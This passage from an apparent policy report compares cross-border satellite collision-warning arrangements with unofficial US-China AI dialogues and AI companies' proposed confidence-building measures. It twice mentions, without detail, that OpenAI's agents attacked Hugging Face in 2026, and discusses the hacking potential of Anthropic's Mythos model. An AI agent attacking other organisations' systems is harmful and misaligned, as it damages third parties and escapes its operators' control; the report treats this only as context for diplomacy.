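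Private warnings fall somewhere in between. If an American company told Beijing directly that an attack had come from criminals and not from the US government, Chinese officials would wonder who had approved the message. If the US contact in the UN directory said the same, they would still be suspicious, but they would know that the US government had made the statement and could hold it to that later. The company would send its evidence through the US government, much as a chemical plant's figures reach the OPCW through the plant's own government.

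That route also has weaknesses, because a government can delay or alter what the company tells it, and the route fails if the official on duty doesn't know whom to call. Governments could keep private lists of company staff who can explain an incident at any hour, without asking a rival to accredit anyone. The 2026 incident channel between the United States and China will need similar lists, since an official asked about a malfunctioning AI model will usually have to get the answer from its developer.

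## Satellite operators and collision warnings between rival states

Satellite companies already send each other safety warnings across borders, whereas the companies shut out of the UN's cyber talks could only propose such exchanges. An operator whose satellite may hit another has a strong reason to contact the other operator, whatever its country. Close approaches can still lead to disputes between governments. After two Starlink satellites came close to China's space station in 2021, Beijing complained to the UN, and the US government had to answer for satellites operated by SpaceX, a private company.

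### Why operators have to share data

Radars and telescopes on the ground measure where a satellite is, and analysts calculate where it will be hours or days later. The forecast is never exact, because small measurement errors grow with time and the thin upper atmosphere slows a satellite by varying amounts.

Suppose analysts predict that two satellites will miss each other by 500 metres, and that they would collide if their centres came within 10 metres. Call the predicted miss distance d, the collision distance R, and the typical error in the forecast σ. If the error is equally likely to lie in any direction across the plane where the satellites pass, the probability of a collision is roughly:

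P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

| Typical error (σ) | Probability of collision at a predicted miss of 500 metres |
|---|---|
| 100 metres | About 1 in 54 million |
| 500 metres | About 1 in 8,200 |
| 2,000 metres | About 1 in 83,000 |

Many operators move a satellite when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. Under that rule, the same predicted miss requires no manoeuvre if the forecast error is 100 metres, but does if the error is 500 metres. At 2,000 metres the probability falls again, but only because the satellites' positions are so uncertain, and the lower figure should not reassure an operator much.

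Only the operator knows in advance when a satellite will fire its engine, and doing so can cause a bigger error in outsiders' predictions of its position than any radar does. If the satellite speeds up by one centimetre per second, a day later it will be about 2.6 kilometres from where they expect it.

On 10 February 2009 Iridium 33, an American communications satellite, hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, about 790 kilometres above Siberia. A public forecast had predicted that they would miss each other by 584 metres and that other pairs of objects would pass closer. The crash left some 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Nobody could have moved Cosmos 2251, but Iridium could have supplied more accurate position data for its own satellite and moved it in time.

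When two working satellites are on course to collide, either operator can prevent the crash. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) treats these cases separately from debris because the operators have to coordinate. If both dodge without telling each other, one may steer into the other's new path. Avoidance manoeuvres are now routine, and Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 in a year, as Pultarova (2026) reports in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

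### The Space Data Association

Three rival communications companies, Inmarsat, Intelsat and SES, founded the Space Data Association, and its warning system began serving them in July 2010, according to Space Daily. The association's director, Tobias Nassif, called the founders "fierce competitors" with a common problem, since a collision "not only affects one but it affects all" (quoted in the Aerospace Corporation's *Industry looks to decentralized approaches to space sustainability* (2022)).

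Members of the Space Data Association send it ephemerides, tables of where their satellites will be at given times, with planned manoeuvres included. They also supply a contact for urgent calls. The association's computers combine these tables with sensor data and public catalogues of objects in orbit, and warn the operators if two objects will pass too close. According to the association's *Who are the SDA* (2026), an alert discloses only the minimum that safety requires.

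Competitors had reason to hesitate before sharing a table of planned manoeuvres, because it is commercially valuable and might be evidence of negligence after an accident. The Space Data Association's *Data Sharing* (2024) acknowledges that some operators might consider even sharing a contact an unacceptable risk.

The association deals with these fears by contract. Members may use the data only for flight safety and a few other listed purposes, and they may not pass it on without the owner's consent. A member that deliberately breaks these rules faces unlimited liability. The contracts fall under the law of the Isle of Man, which lets one member sue another directly even though each has signed only with the association.

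These companies are parties to their arrangement in a stronger sense than the members of the security industry's association are, because a competitor can sue them. In 2024 the Space Data Association reported that nobody had ever alleged misuse of the data, which is encouraging, though the record covers only operators that chose to join. Cacioni (2024), in *Non-Governmental Entity Support for Public/Private Sector Data Sharing*, put the membership at just over 30 public and private operators and urged governments to make data sharing compulsory.

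AI developers could copy the contract and pool incident reports under similar rules, but the incentive to disclose would be harder to reproduce. A satellite operator that hides a manoeuvre may lose its own satellite, whereas the harm from a hidden AI incident may fall mostly on other people.

### Agreements with the US military and its civilian successor

The US military screens active satellites for possible collisions and warns their operators. According to the Secure World Foundation's *AMOS Dialogue 2013 Summary* (2013), operators could receive emergency warnings without any agreement and could get the basic catalogue with a free account on the military's website, Space-Track. They had to sign a data-sharing agreement to get help with planning a manoeuvre or a launch.

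A company could therefore make its own agreement with a foreign military command without its government negotiating for it. The Space Data Association signed one too, according to Space Daily's *Association of satellite operators joins program for space safety*. The agreement probably improved the association's warnings, but it gives a Russian or Chinese operator some reason to wonder who might see the data.

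A 2018 presidential directive told the Commerce Department to take over basic safety warnings so that the military could concentrate on defence, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026). The office's *TraCSS User Agreement and Data Use Terms* (2025) allows companies, governments and international organisations to register as satellite operators. Most of the data is public, but registered operators also receive other users' contact details and warnings about their own spacecraft. A Chinese company might find it easier to register with a commerce department than with a military command, although both belong to the same government.

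Many satellite operators are still hard to reach. In 2025 one operator counted 1,600 satellites in the region where it flew and had no contact details for about half of them. It wrote to the roughly 60 operators whose addresses it had, and eight replied, according to the AMOS Conference's *International SSA Data Providers and Satellite Owner/Operators Workshop Key Findings* (2026). A telephone number doesn't always help. Amazon once called a Korean operator about a possible collision, and the person who answered said they had not ordered anything from Amazon. A Korean-speaking employee cleared up the confusion.

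### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

When diplomats drafted the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States wanted to leave room for companies. Their compromise, article VI, lets companies operate in space but makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", including private ones. Private activities "require authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

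Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is much stricter than the general rules on state responsibility, which usually don't attribute a company's conduct to the state. A government that complains about a Starlink satellite does not have to show that American officials directed SpaceX, but it does have to show that the way the satellite was operated broke a rule. For a near miss, the most likely rule is article IX, which requires states to conduct their activities with "due regard" to the interests of others. That phrase is vague enough that states could easily disagree about whether a near miss violates it.

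In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) helps supervise satellite operators. SpaceX reports to it twice a year on its avoidance manoeuvres and also uses the reports to complain about other operators. In one report, it told the FCC that some operators of manoeuvring satellites had failed to upload their ephemerides for long periods (Altagrove's *SpaceX 148,696 Starlink collision maneuvers in 6 months*). The FCC can press operators that need an American licence to do better, but it has no such leverage over most Chinese or Russian operators.

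No treaty contains an equivalent for AI of article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. If two states adopted one, each would have to license and keep watching its AI developers, and would be responsible for any incident they caused. That would be a larger commitment than governments made in 1967, when the private satellite industry barely existed, because over a billion people already use AI models.

### China's complaint about Starlink

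In a note to the UN dated 3 December 2021, China reported that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites. By 24 June, Starlink-1095 had lowered its orbit from about 555 kilometres to about 382, near the station's altitude, and the station moved to avoid it on 1 July. On 21 October the station moved again to avoid Starlink-2305. Three astronauts were on board each time, according to SpaceNews.

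Starlink-2305 was manoeuvring continuously. China said it did not know the satellite's plan and found the error in its forecast hard to assess, according to *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (The Space Review, 2022). Only SpaceX could have told the Chinese controllers the plan.

Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks satellites, confirmed both close passes from public data. He calculated that the two would have come within a kilometre of each other in October if the station had stayed on course. In July the Starlink satellite seems to have made a small avoidance manoeuvre around the same time as the station. McDowell found no sign that the operators had talked beforehand, so they were probably lucky that the two moves did not cancel out.

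The United States replied in the U.S. Mission to the UN in Vienna's *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* (2022). It said that US Space Command had not estimated a significant probability of collision in either case, and that neither event had met the threshold for an emergency warning. If either had, the United States said, it would have written directly to China's designated contact, as it had done with urgent warnings since 2014.

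Both governments may have been right about the risk. If American analysts had SpaceX's planned path, their error in predicting the satellite's position would have been small, and a miss of one kilometre would have been safe. Without the plan, Chinese analysts would have had to allow for a much larger error. Outsiders could not test this explanation because the United States published neither its threshold nor its calculated probabilities.

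In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2022* (2022), Zhao said the United States was in no position to set a threshold for collision warnings unilaterally. The World Economic Forum's *Space Situational Awareness Data and Information Sharing Principles* (2024) suggested that those who issue warnings should share their criteria and thresholds. Governments that exchange warnings about AI would run into the same dispute if each decided alone which incidents were serious enough to report.

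The two governments also disagreed about whether China had tried to contact the American side. Zhao said Chinese authorities had e-mailed the Americans several times after the incidents and received no reply. The United States said it was unaware of any attempt to contact Space Command, SpaceX or any other American body before China went to the UN. Neither government is known to have published the e-mails or named the addresses they were sent to. Both could be telling the truth if the e-mails went to an inbox that nobody read.

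In November 2021, SpaceX vice president Bill Gerstenmaier said that the company checked for close approaches to the Chinese space station and gave the information to the State Department. He added, "I don't know what happens after." SpaceX could supply good data without knowing whether it reached the people in danger.

When a satellite operator doesn't explain a satellite's movements, a suspicious government can come up with its own explanation. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Two close encounters of Starlink satellites possibly aimed to test China's sensibility* (2021), quoted experts who thought SpaceX might have been testing how China would respond. No evidence of that has emerged, and Starlink-1095 was descending for disposal. A message from SpaceX explaining the descent would have made the theory harder to believe.

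China asked the UN to remind the United States of its treaty duties. The UN space office has no official role in mediating such disputes, according to SpaceWatch.Global (2022). The United States wanted direct talks between the two governments, and Zhao said China was ready for a long-term channel. On 12 February 2022, China announced that it had begun publishing the station's orbit every day. This helped other operators avoid the station but did not give them anyone to contact.

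### Direct contact since 2023

In October 2023 the head of the US Office of Space Commerce met Chinese counterparts in Baku to discuss tracking data. SpaceNews found no plans for further meetings. American officials were still complaining that China rarely acknowledged their warnings.

NASA had been using e-mail and electronic drop boxes to warn Chinese officials of possible collisions and tell them that NASA would move and China should hold still. Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, said that often nobody answered. In one case the Chinese satellite moved anyway, without causing harm. The Wolf Amendment, a US law, makes coordination harder by preventing most direct dealings between NASA and Chinese state bodies.

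On 1 October 2025 China's space agency warned NASA that one of its satellites might collide with one of NASA's, recommended that NASA hold still and offered to move its own. NASA's Alvin Drew called it the first such message, according to The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety*. Werner (2025), *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination*, reports that the operator of a Chinese constellation also contacted SpaceX.

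Companies seem to have been ahead of their governments in coordinating with operators in rival states. At the September 2025 workshop organised with the AMOS Conference, Western operators said they had been arranging avoidance manoeuvres with individuals in China, and that Chinese commercial operators were interested in doing more. A US operator's guide to approaching official Chinese channels had also helped. These contacts took a lot of work and depended on personal relationships, so they may not survive a change of staff or a tenfold increase in satellites.

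Chinese and American companies complain about the same things. Peng Zhang of GalaxySpace, a Chinese company planning its own constellation, said the company knew whom to ask about radio frequencies but not about satellite operations. Peng wanted a code of conduct, while SpaceX and Amazon mostly wanted contact details. SpaceX suggested that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, could help operators exchange information. The Chinese state operator SatNet has since joined Starlink in supporting binding traffic rules, according to Altagrove's *China's SatNet operator joins Starlink, Kuiper*.

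The next public quarrel came within weeks of Drew's announcement at the Sydney conference. In December 2025 the Chinese company CAS Space launched nine spacecraft, one of which passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite. Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive in charge of Starlink, said on X that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with existing satellites (*Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*).

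According to heise online's *Dangerously Close*, CAS Space denied responsibility, saying that it had followed the required launch procedure and that the near miss happened after the satellite's operator took over. The two accounts are compatible, which suggests that nobody was clearly responsible for warning SpaceX during the handover.

Cao Meng, vice-president of the Chinese company Emposat, thought SpaceX was using the episode to press others to publish their ephemerides. Cao told Jiemian News, in *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*, that companies could not settle data sharing alone and governments had to make the rules. That is a fair point about Chinese operators in particular, because a company can decide to answer a foreign competitor's e-mail but probably needs official approval to hand over the planned movements of a whole constellation.

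Nicolls repeated the call at the 2026 International Astronautical Congress in Turkey and showed a chart of operators that did not share data. Many were Chinese or Russian, but some were American, European or Japanese (Sayers, 2026, *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*). So a year after China's first message to NASA, occasional warnings had not yet turned into regular exchanges of data.

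### Starlink in Ukraine

Two months after China's complaint became public, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. SpaceX switched on Starlink there within days, and Ukrainian forces came to depend on it to communicate at the front and control drones. In 2023 the US Defense Department began paying for some of the service. SpaceX was now supplying one side in a war while also asking every satellite operator to share data for safety.

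In September 2022 SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused an emergency request from Ukraine to extend satellite coverage to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. SpaceX was still not neutral, and Russia did not treat it as such. That October, a Russian diplomat told the UN that commercial satellites serving an enemy could be legitimate targets for retaliation.

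According to MERICS's *Orbital geopolitics*, Starlink's use in Ukraine led China's military to study low Earth orbit closely, and two Chinese state-led projects plan to launch almost 28,000 satellites. Chinese officers who expect Starlink to serve American forces in a future war have reason to be careful about what they share with its owner, SpaceX. Precise predicted positions for Chinese satellites would help SpaceX avoid collisions, but they could also help the US military track those satellites if Washington ordered the company to hand them over.

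Still, Starlink's part in the war probably doesn't explain most of China's reluctance. Contact was already poor in 2021, before the invasion, and improved in 2025, during the war. China's own constellations are a more likely reason for the improvement. Once a country has thousands of satellites in low orbit, it has much more to lose by ignoring a collision warning, whoever sends it.

Safety data from a distrusted company can also be useful because the recipient can check it. China can use radar to check whether a Starlink satellite follows its published path, and publishing a false path would endanger SpaceX's own satellite. Radar could not confirm an American company's report that it had shut down a malfunctioning AI model. SpaceX may face this problem too, since Nicolls now runs its AI business as well as Starlink.

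## Unofficial dialogues that include AI developers

Satellite operators have to contact foreign competitors when their spacecraft are about to collide. AI developers in rival countries have no such routine business with each other. Much of their contact takes place in Track 2 talks, which are private meetings of experts who don't represent their governments. (Track 1 talks are between officials, and Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts.)

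Company staff at a Track 2 meeting can sometimes make commitments for their employer, although no participant can commit a state. At a meeting in Singapore in April 2026, a Chinese participant asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. The company refused, and the White House was alarmed when it learned of the exchange.

### How Track 2 talks reach officials

A think tank or university usually organises the talks and chooses the guests. Some hosts apply the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, hosted one such forum on AI cooperation in July 2026, according to its *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, took part in several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will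 discuss AI* (2026), Sacks says people speak more candidly in such dialogues because they don't have to reach a public consensus.

After an unofficial dialogue, participants brief officials, who can use the ideas or ignore them. R. David Edelman, a former US official now at MIT, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over the results. Edelman adds that officials rarely have time to hold 100 hours of discussion or write 50-page studies themselves.

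Officials can also raise their own ideas through unofficial dialogues. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China cut off direct talks between the Chinese and US militaries. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that the US side used Track 2 meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. American officials then negotiated through formal channels, and the two presidents agreed in 2023 to restart the talks.

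This is fairly direct evidence, because Beran was one of the officials using the channel. However, Beran will soon head an organisation that runs Track 2 dialogues. The talks had also existed before, and restarting them was probably easier than persuading a government to accept something new.

In 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in Track 2 talks on military AI, said the agreement was possible only because of years of quiet dialogue. But AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the official talks held in Geneva that May. Both could have contributed, with experts preparing the idea and officials agreeing on the wording, but it is hard to prove that the agreement would have been impossible without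 the quiet dialogue.

### Pugwash and the missile defence treaty

The Pugwash Conferences are the standard example of Track 2 success. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957 to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. At meetings in the 1960s, American participants argued against missile defenses because they could speed up the arms race. A country that feared its missiles would no longer get through would build more of them.

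Many Soviet participants were unconvinced at first because the weapon was purely defensive. In 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument from US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. Yet in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two missile defence sites.

The order of events is consistent with Soviet scientists taking the argument home and gradually persuading their government. Some of them held senior posts in the Academy of Sciences and had access to the leadership. But both governments had other reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and the American programme survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. Moscow could also expect the United States to build a better system than its own. The scientists probably made the idea familiar in Moscow before officials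 negotiated over it, but nobody can show that the treaty depended on them.

An AI company's employee has a commercial interest in discussions about limiting AI models, because the company could lose customers. The Pugwash scientists had no customers to lose from limits on missile defences, though some had worked on weapons or advised governments.

### Who attended the AI dialogues

Chinese and Western experts had 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI by September 2026, according to a count by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, cited in Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Company staff played very different roles in the best-known of these dialogues.

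| Dialogue | Western side | Chinese side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua, since about 2019 | Think-tank experts, academics and former officials | Experts led by Tsinghua University | Policy ideas for both governments |
| Geneva, July and October 2023 | Scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere | Tsinghua and other state institutions | Discussion of risks and of investment in safety research |
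| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since October 2023 | Mostly university scientists | Mostly university scientists | Public statements, including proposed "red lines" |
| Singapore, April 2026 | Included Anthropic staff | Included a think-tank representative | A refused request for access to Mythos |

The Brookings–Tsinghua series is closest to the Pugwash model. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who works on it, says that several meetings may seem to achieve nothing before one makes a sudden advance. In summer 2026 Edelman and a Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, described their work together at a UN conference in Geneva. After seven years, the series has a modest but visible result in two experts who can explain each other's positions in public. Its effect on either government's policy is much harder to see.

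The 2023 Geneva meetings stayed secret until the Financial Times reported them. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* cites a participant who said the organisers briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand. One person involved told the Financial Times that there was no way to set international safety standards "without an agreement between this group of actors".

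ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent from that group, according to DailyAI, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part. American and Canadian companies were therefore talking mainly to Chinese academics and state institutions. A Tsinghua professor could not promise that ByteDance would test its models the way an OpenAI employee said OpenAI did.

Chinese AI companies do work with American ones on narrower technical subjects. GZERO's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* describes how Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta in developing security standards for language models through the Geneva-based World Digital Technology Academy. Security standards are useful to a company's own customers, so the company has a reason to take part even if it doubts that diplomacy will achieve anything.

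Senior computer scientists, rather than companies, lead the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including a ban on copying or improving themselves without human approval. Scientists can publish such a statement without consulting a company's lawyers, but they can't make any developer follow it.

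Some evidence suggests that ideas from abroad reach Chinese policy. The Carnegie Endowment treats the creation of CnAISDA, a Chinese AI safety association, as a sign that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. But CnAISDA's creation doesn't show which meetings, papers or people spread the ideas, and Chinese researchers could have read the same papers without attending a dialogue.

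### The request for Mythos

The Carnegie Endowment hosted a closed-door meeting in Singapore. Anthropic had shared Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, with selected companies but not with the public. According to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff at the meeting and pressed for access to the model, but the staff refused.

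News outlets soon described this as a refusal to Beijing. Semafor, for example, wrote that Anthropic had "refused to give Beijing access". But the person who asked worked for a think tank. The link to the Chinese government rests on unnamed US officials, who told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. They may well be right, since a private expert would have had little use for such a model. But they were officials of the rival government, and a think-tank employee might have made the request on their own initiative to impress superiors at home.

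The refusal is easier to explain than the request, because Anthropic could not easily have granted access for defence alone. China could have used Mythos to find and repair flaws in its banks' software, but much of the world runs the same software, so Chinese hackers could also have used the model to find where to attack American banks.

National Security Council officials were alarmed when they heard about the exchange. Two months later, on 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to limit Mythos and its consumer version, Fable 5, to US citizens. The order would have shut out even Anthropic's own foreign employees. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the government acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to the model. On 26 June the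 government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

The reaction in Beijing is harder to establish. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, says he had heard conflicting accounts from people in contact with the Chinese bureaucracy. Some officials reportedly dismissed Mythos as one more cyber problem, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that by August, officials in Beijing were worried about the hacking abilities of American models. Later that month, China publicly rebuked Anthropic while setting out its terms for official AI talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI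 Dialogue* (2026). These reports don't prove that the refusal in Singapore caused lasting resentment.

The refusal did not prevent official talks either. In May, a month after the Singapore meeting, the two presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the White House under President Biden, thinks Mythos had made the Trump administration take AI safety more seriously. If he is right, Anthropic influenced diplomacy more by building Mythos than by attending the meeting.

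### Can a company speak informally?

Academics at a Track 2 meeting can change their minds the next day with little consequence. Anthropic's staff in Singapore were answering for a company that controlled what the other side wanted, so their refusal was a decision. Agreeing would have been a much bigger decision, because it would have affected American security in ways that no official had weighed.

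The Chinese government could also disown a think-tank employee's remarks more easily than Anthropic could have disowned its own staff if they had offered access. The American government had neither asked nor answered the question, but the exchange still became an issue between the two governments in the week of their summit.

A developer could avoid some of these problems by sending researchers who know about testing and failures but have no say over access to its models, and by telling the hosts in advance that these researchers will not discuss individual requests. The organisers in Geneva went further and briefed governments beforehand, which reduces surprises but makes the meeting less independent. If American officials tell company staff what to say, Chinese participants will reasonably treat what the staff say as the US government's position.

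Closeness to government is a larger worry on the Chinese side. The Chinese institutions in Geneva in 2023 belonged to the state, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies. An American engineer might think aloud among fellow researchers and later learn that a government had received a detailed account. But the Western think-tank side also includes many former officials, and the talks are often held because participants can reach decision-makers. If Soviet scientists did influence the missile defence treaty, they could because Moscow listened to them.

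### What developers can usefully share

Governments can use the same words about AI and mean different things. In July 2026 President Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel, a former US diplomat, points out that such terms can mean protecting users or protecting a country's technology from foreigners. Before two states promise to report a "loss of control", they need to know whether the term covers a model that fails to follow an instruction in a test, or only one that escapes into other people's computers. Developers see both and can supply examples.

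Chinese experts have asked for similar work. Xiao wants exchanges on terminology and testing, exercises in which each side works through an imagined AI emergency, and ways to communicate about AI incidents. Xiao particularly fears that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Company engineers would be useful in these exercises because they can interpret a model's logs.

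Developers have the most to offer on testing, but they could also reveal too much about it. Chinese developers test far less for the most extreme risks than American ones do, according to Sheehan, and helping them improve would make everyone safer. But a team that learns how to test a model for a dangerous ability may also learn how to build that ability. Sheehan concludes that the two sides could still share fairly general information.

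*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) draws a similar line. Singer, who convenes Track 2 dialogues on AI at Carnegie, would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Singer says they should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge they feed into models. Singer wants the US government to work closely with developers to decide what can be shared, while staying alert to the companies' own interests.

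In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared rules on AI. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that extensive testing and verification would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to afford. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave the Council a different view. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team from using them for defence, so it turned to an open Chinese model. A dialogue that invited only Anthropic and OpenAI would leave out that experience, and their proposals could look like neutral technical advice even though both companies have an interest in the outcome.

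In a widely read post that September, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply to everyone (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). One researcher's opinion is not company policy, but it suggests that personal contact between engineers would start with suspicion.

Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue official AI safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. This argument may help persuade Congress, but a Chinese company could take it as a reason not to send its engineers.

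### Unofficial talks since official ones resumed

Attendance was already a problem in 2026. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* quotes a complaint from May that it had become increasingly hard to put senior Western figures in direct contact with China on AI. But that summer's dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing suggest that experts were still willing to travel. Shanahan had noticed a change among Chinese participants, who now admitted that China was behind in some areas but thought AI too important not to discuss.

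Participants in these talks may overrate what governments will accept. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in Track 2 or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel recruited most of the thirteen through personal contacts, so their answers can't be taken as the general opinion in either field. Still, the former officials' doubts deserve some weight because they had seen many talks with China fail.

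A good idea from a dialogue may still not reach the right officials in the US government. At least nine American agencies and offices help oversee advanced AI, and none is clearly responsible for model testing, release decisions or diplomacy with China, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A developer returning from a dialogue might brief the Commerce Department, and the Treasury, which took a leading part in the 2026 talks, might never hear about it.

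Kimmel suggests that governments publicly ask companies and scientists what the official talks should cover, as Washington did when it planned a US–China trade board in 2026. Respondents would be less candid in writing than in a closed meeting. But officials could compare different developers' advice, and a company that wanted lighter obligations for itself would have to argue for them openly.

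## Voluntary commitments made by AI companies

Company staff can take part in unofficial dialogues without promising anything. But since 2023, AI companies have made public promises about how they will test, report on and limit their models, and some of their employees have proposed confidence-building measures that companies could run.

### The 2023 workshop and its six measures

In 2023 OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on CBMs for foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The proceedings (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) are probably the first detailed proposal for CBMs in which AI companies would do much of the work. Ten of the 23 named authors worked for such companies, though they did not write on their employers' behalf: five for OpenAI, two each for Anthropic and Hugging Face, and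 one for Microsoft. None of the 23 came from a Chinese or Russian institution.

Companies or governments could carry out the six measures, according to Shoker and colleagues, but some depend much more on governments than others.

| Measure | Purpose | What a company can do alone | What needs a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Let rivals ask who or what caused an escalation | Keep an expert on call | The line itself, and the decision to answer it |
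| Incident sharing | Spread lessons from failures and near misses | Tell other developers | Reports from one state to another |
| System cards | Describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Publish them | Cards for military systems |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Show whether AI made an image, video or text | Label what its own models produce | A promise to label AI content used in diplomacy |
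| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | Find dangerous abilities and rehearse emergencies | Test models with other companies | Exercises between rival states' officials |
| Sharing datasets and evaluations | Help developers train models to refuse dangerous requests | Share public information | Permission to share controlled information about weapons |

Companies can contribute least to hotlines. The workshop's participants thought states could use a hotline to establish whether a person or a machine had caused an escalation. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later identified it correctly, but the crew relied on the first reading. Nobody in Tehran could have known from the outside how the system and the crew had each contributed.

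A hotline also fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, and no company could have changed that.

Publishing system cards requires little new work from companies, since several developers already published them. But outsiders often can't check a card, because it may describe a version of the model that the public cannot use. Shoker and colleagues add that a military rival might have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do. They therefore also want joint testing. Their example of a large joint exercise is Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre runs. It drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Their other suggestion, that UNIDIR host an exercise, is more promising because a NATO exercise is a poor model for rivals.

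Compressing an image file is enough to remove some watermarks, and someone can add a false watermark to a genuine picture. States may also prefer some AI content to stay untraceable, as they do with cyberattacks.

Datasets are easier to share because research on making models safer is fairly separate from research on making them more capable. A company can give a competitor a list of questions that a model should refuse to answer without revealing how to build a better model. But American export rules restrict some of the most useful material, such as technical information about weapons, so many developers test their models only with information that the rules don't cover.

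The participants could not settle what counts as an incident, why a company would report one, or how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. They also left out cyber risks because they thought the subject needed its own forum. That gap became more obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Employees of both companies had helped write the proposal.

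The best argument in the proceedings for involving companies is that a government cannot easily reassure a rival about AI systems if its own negotiators do not know what developers inside its borders have built. This would justify using companies as advisers, and perhaps requiring them to report, but it does not show that they should sign any agreement.

### What states would accept in 2024

UNIDIR presented a different list to governments at its workshop in late May 2024. Delegates scored 16 options, grouped under ten measures, from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for both political acceptability and likely impact. UNIDIR had invited only selected states, and Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently.

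| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice and lessons from testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Promote unofficial exchanges among scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
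| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
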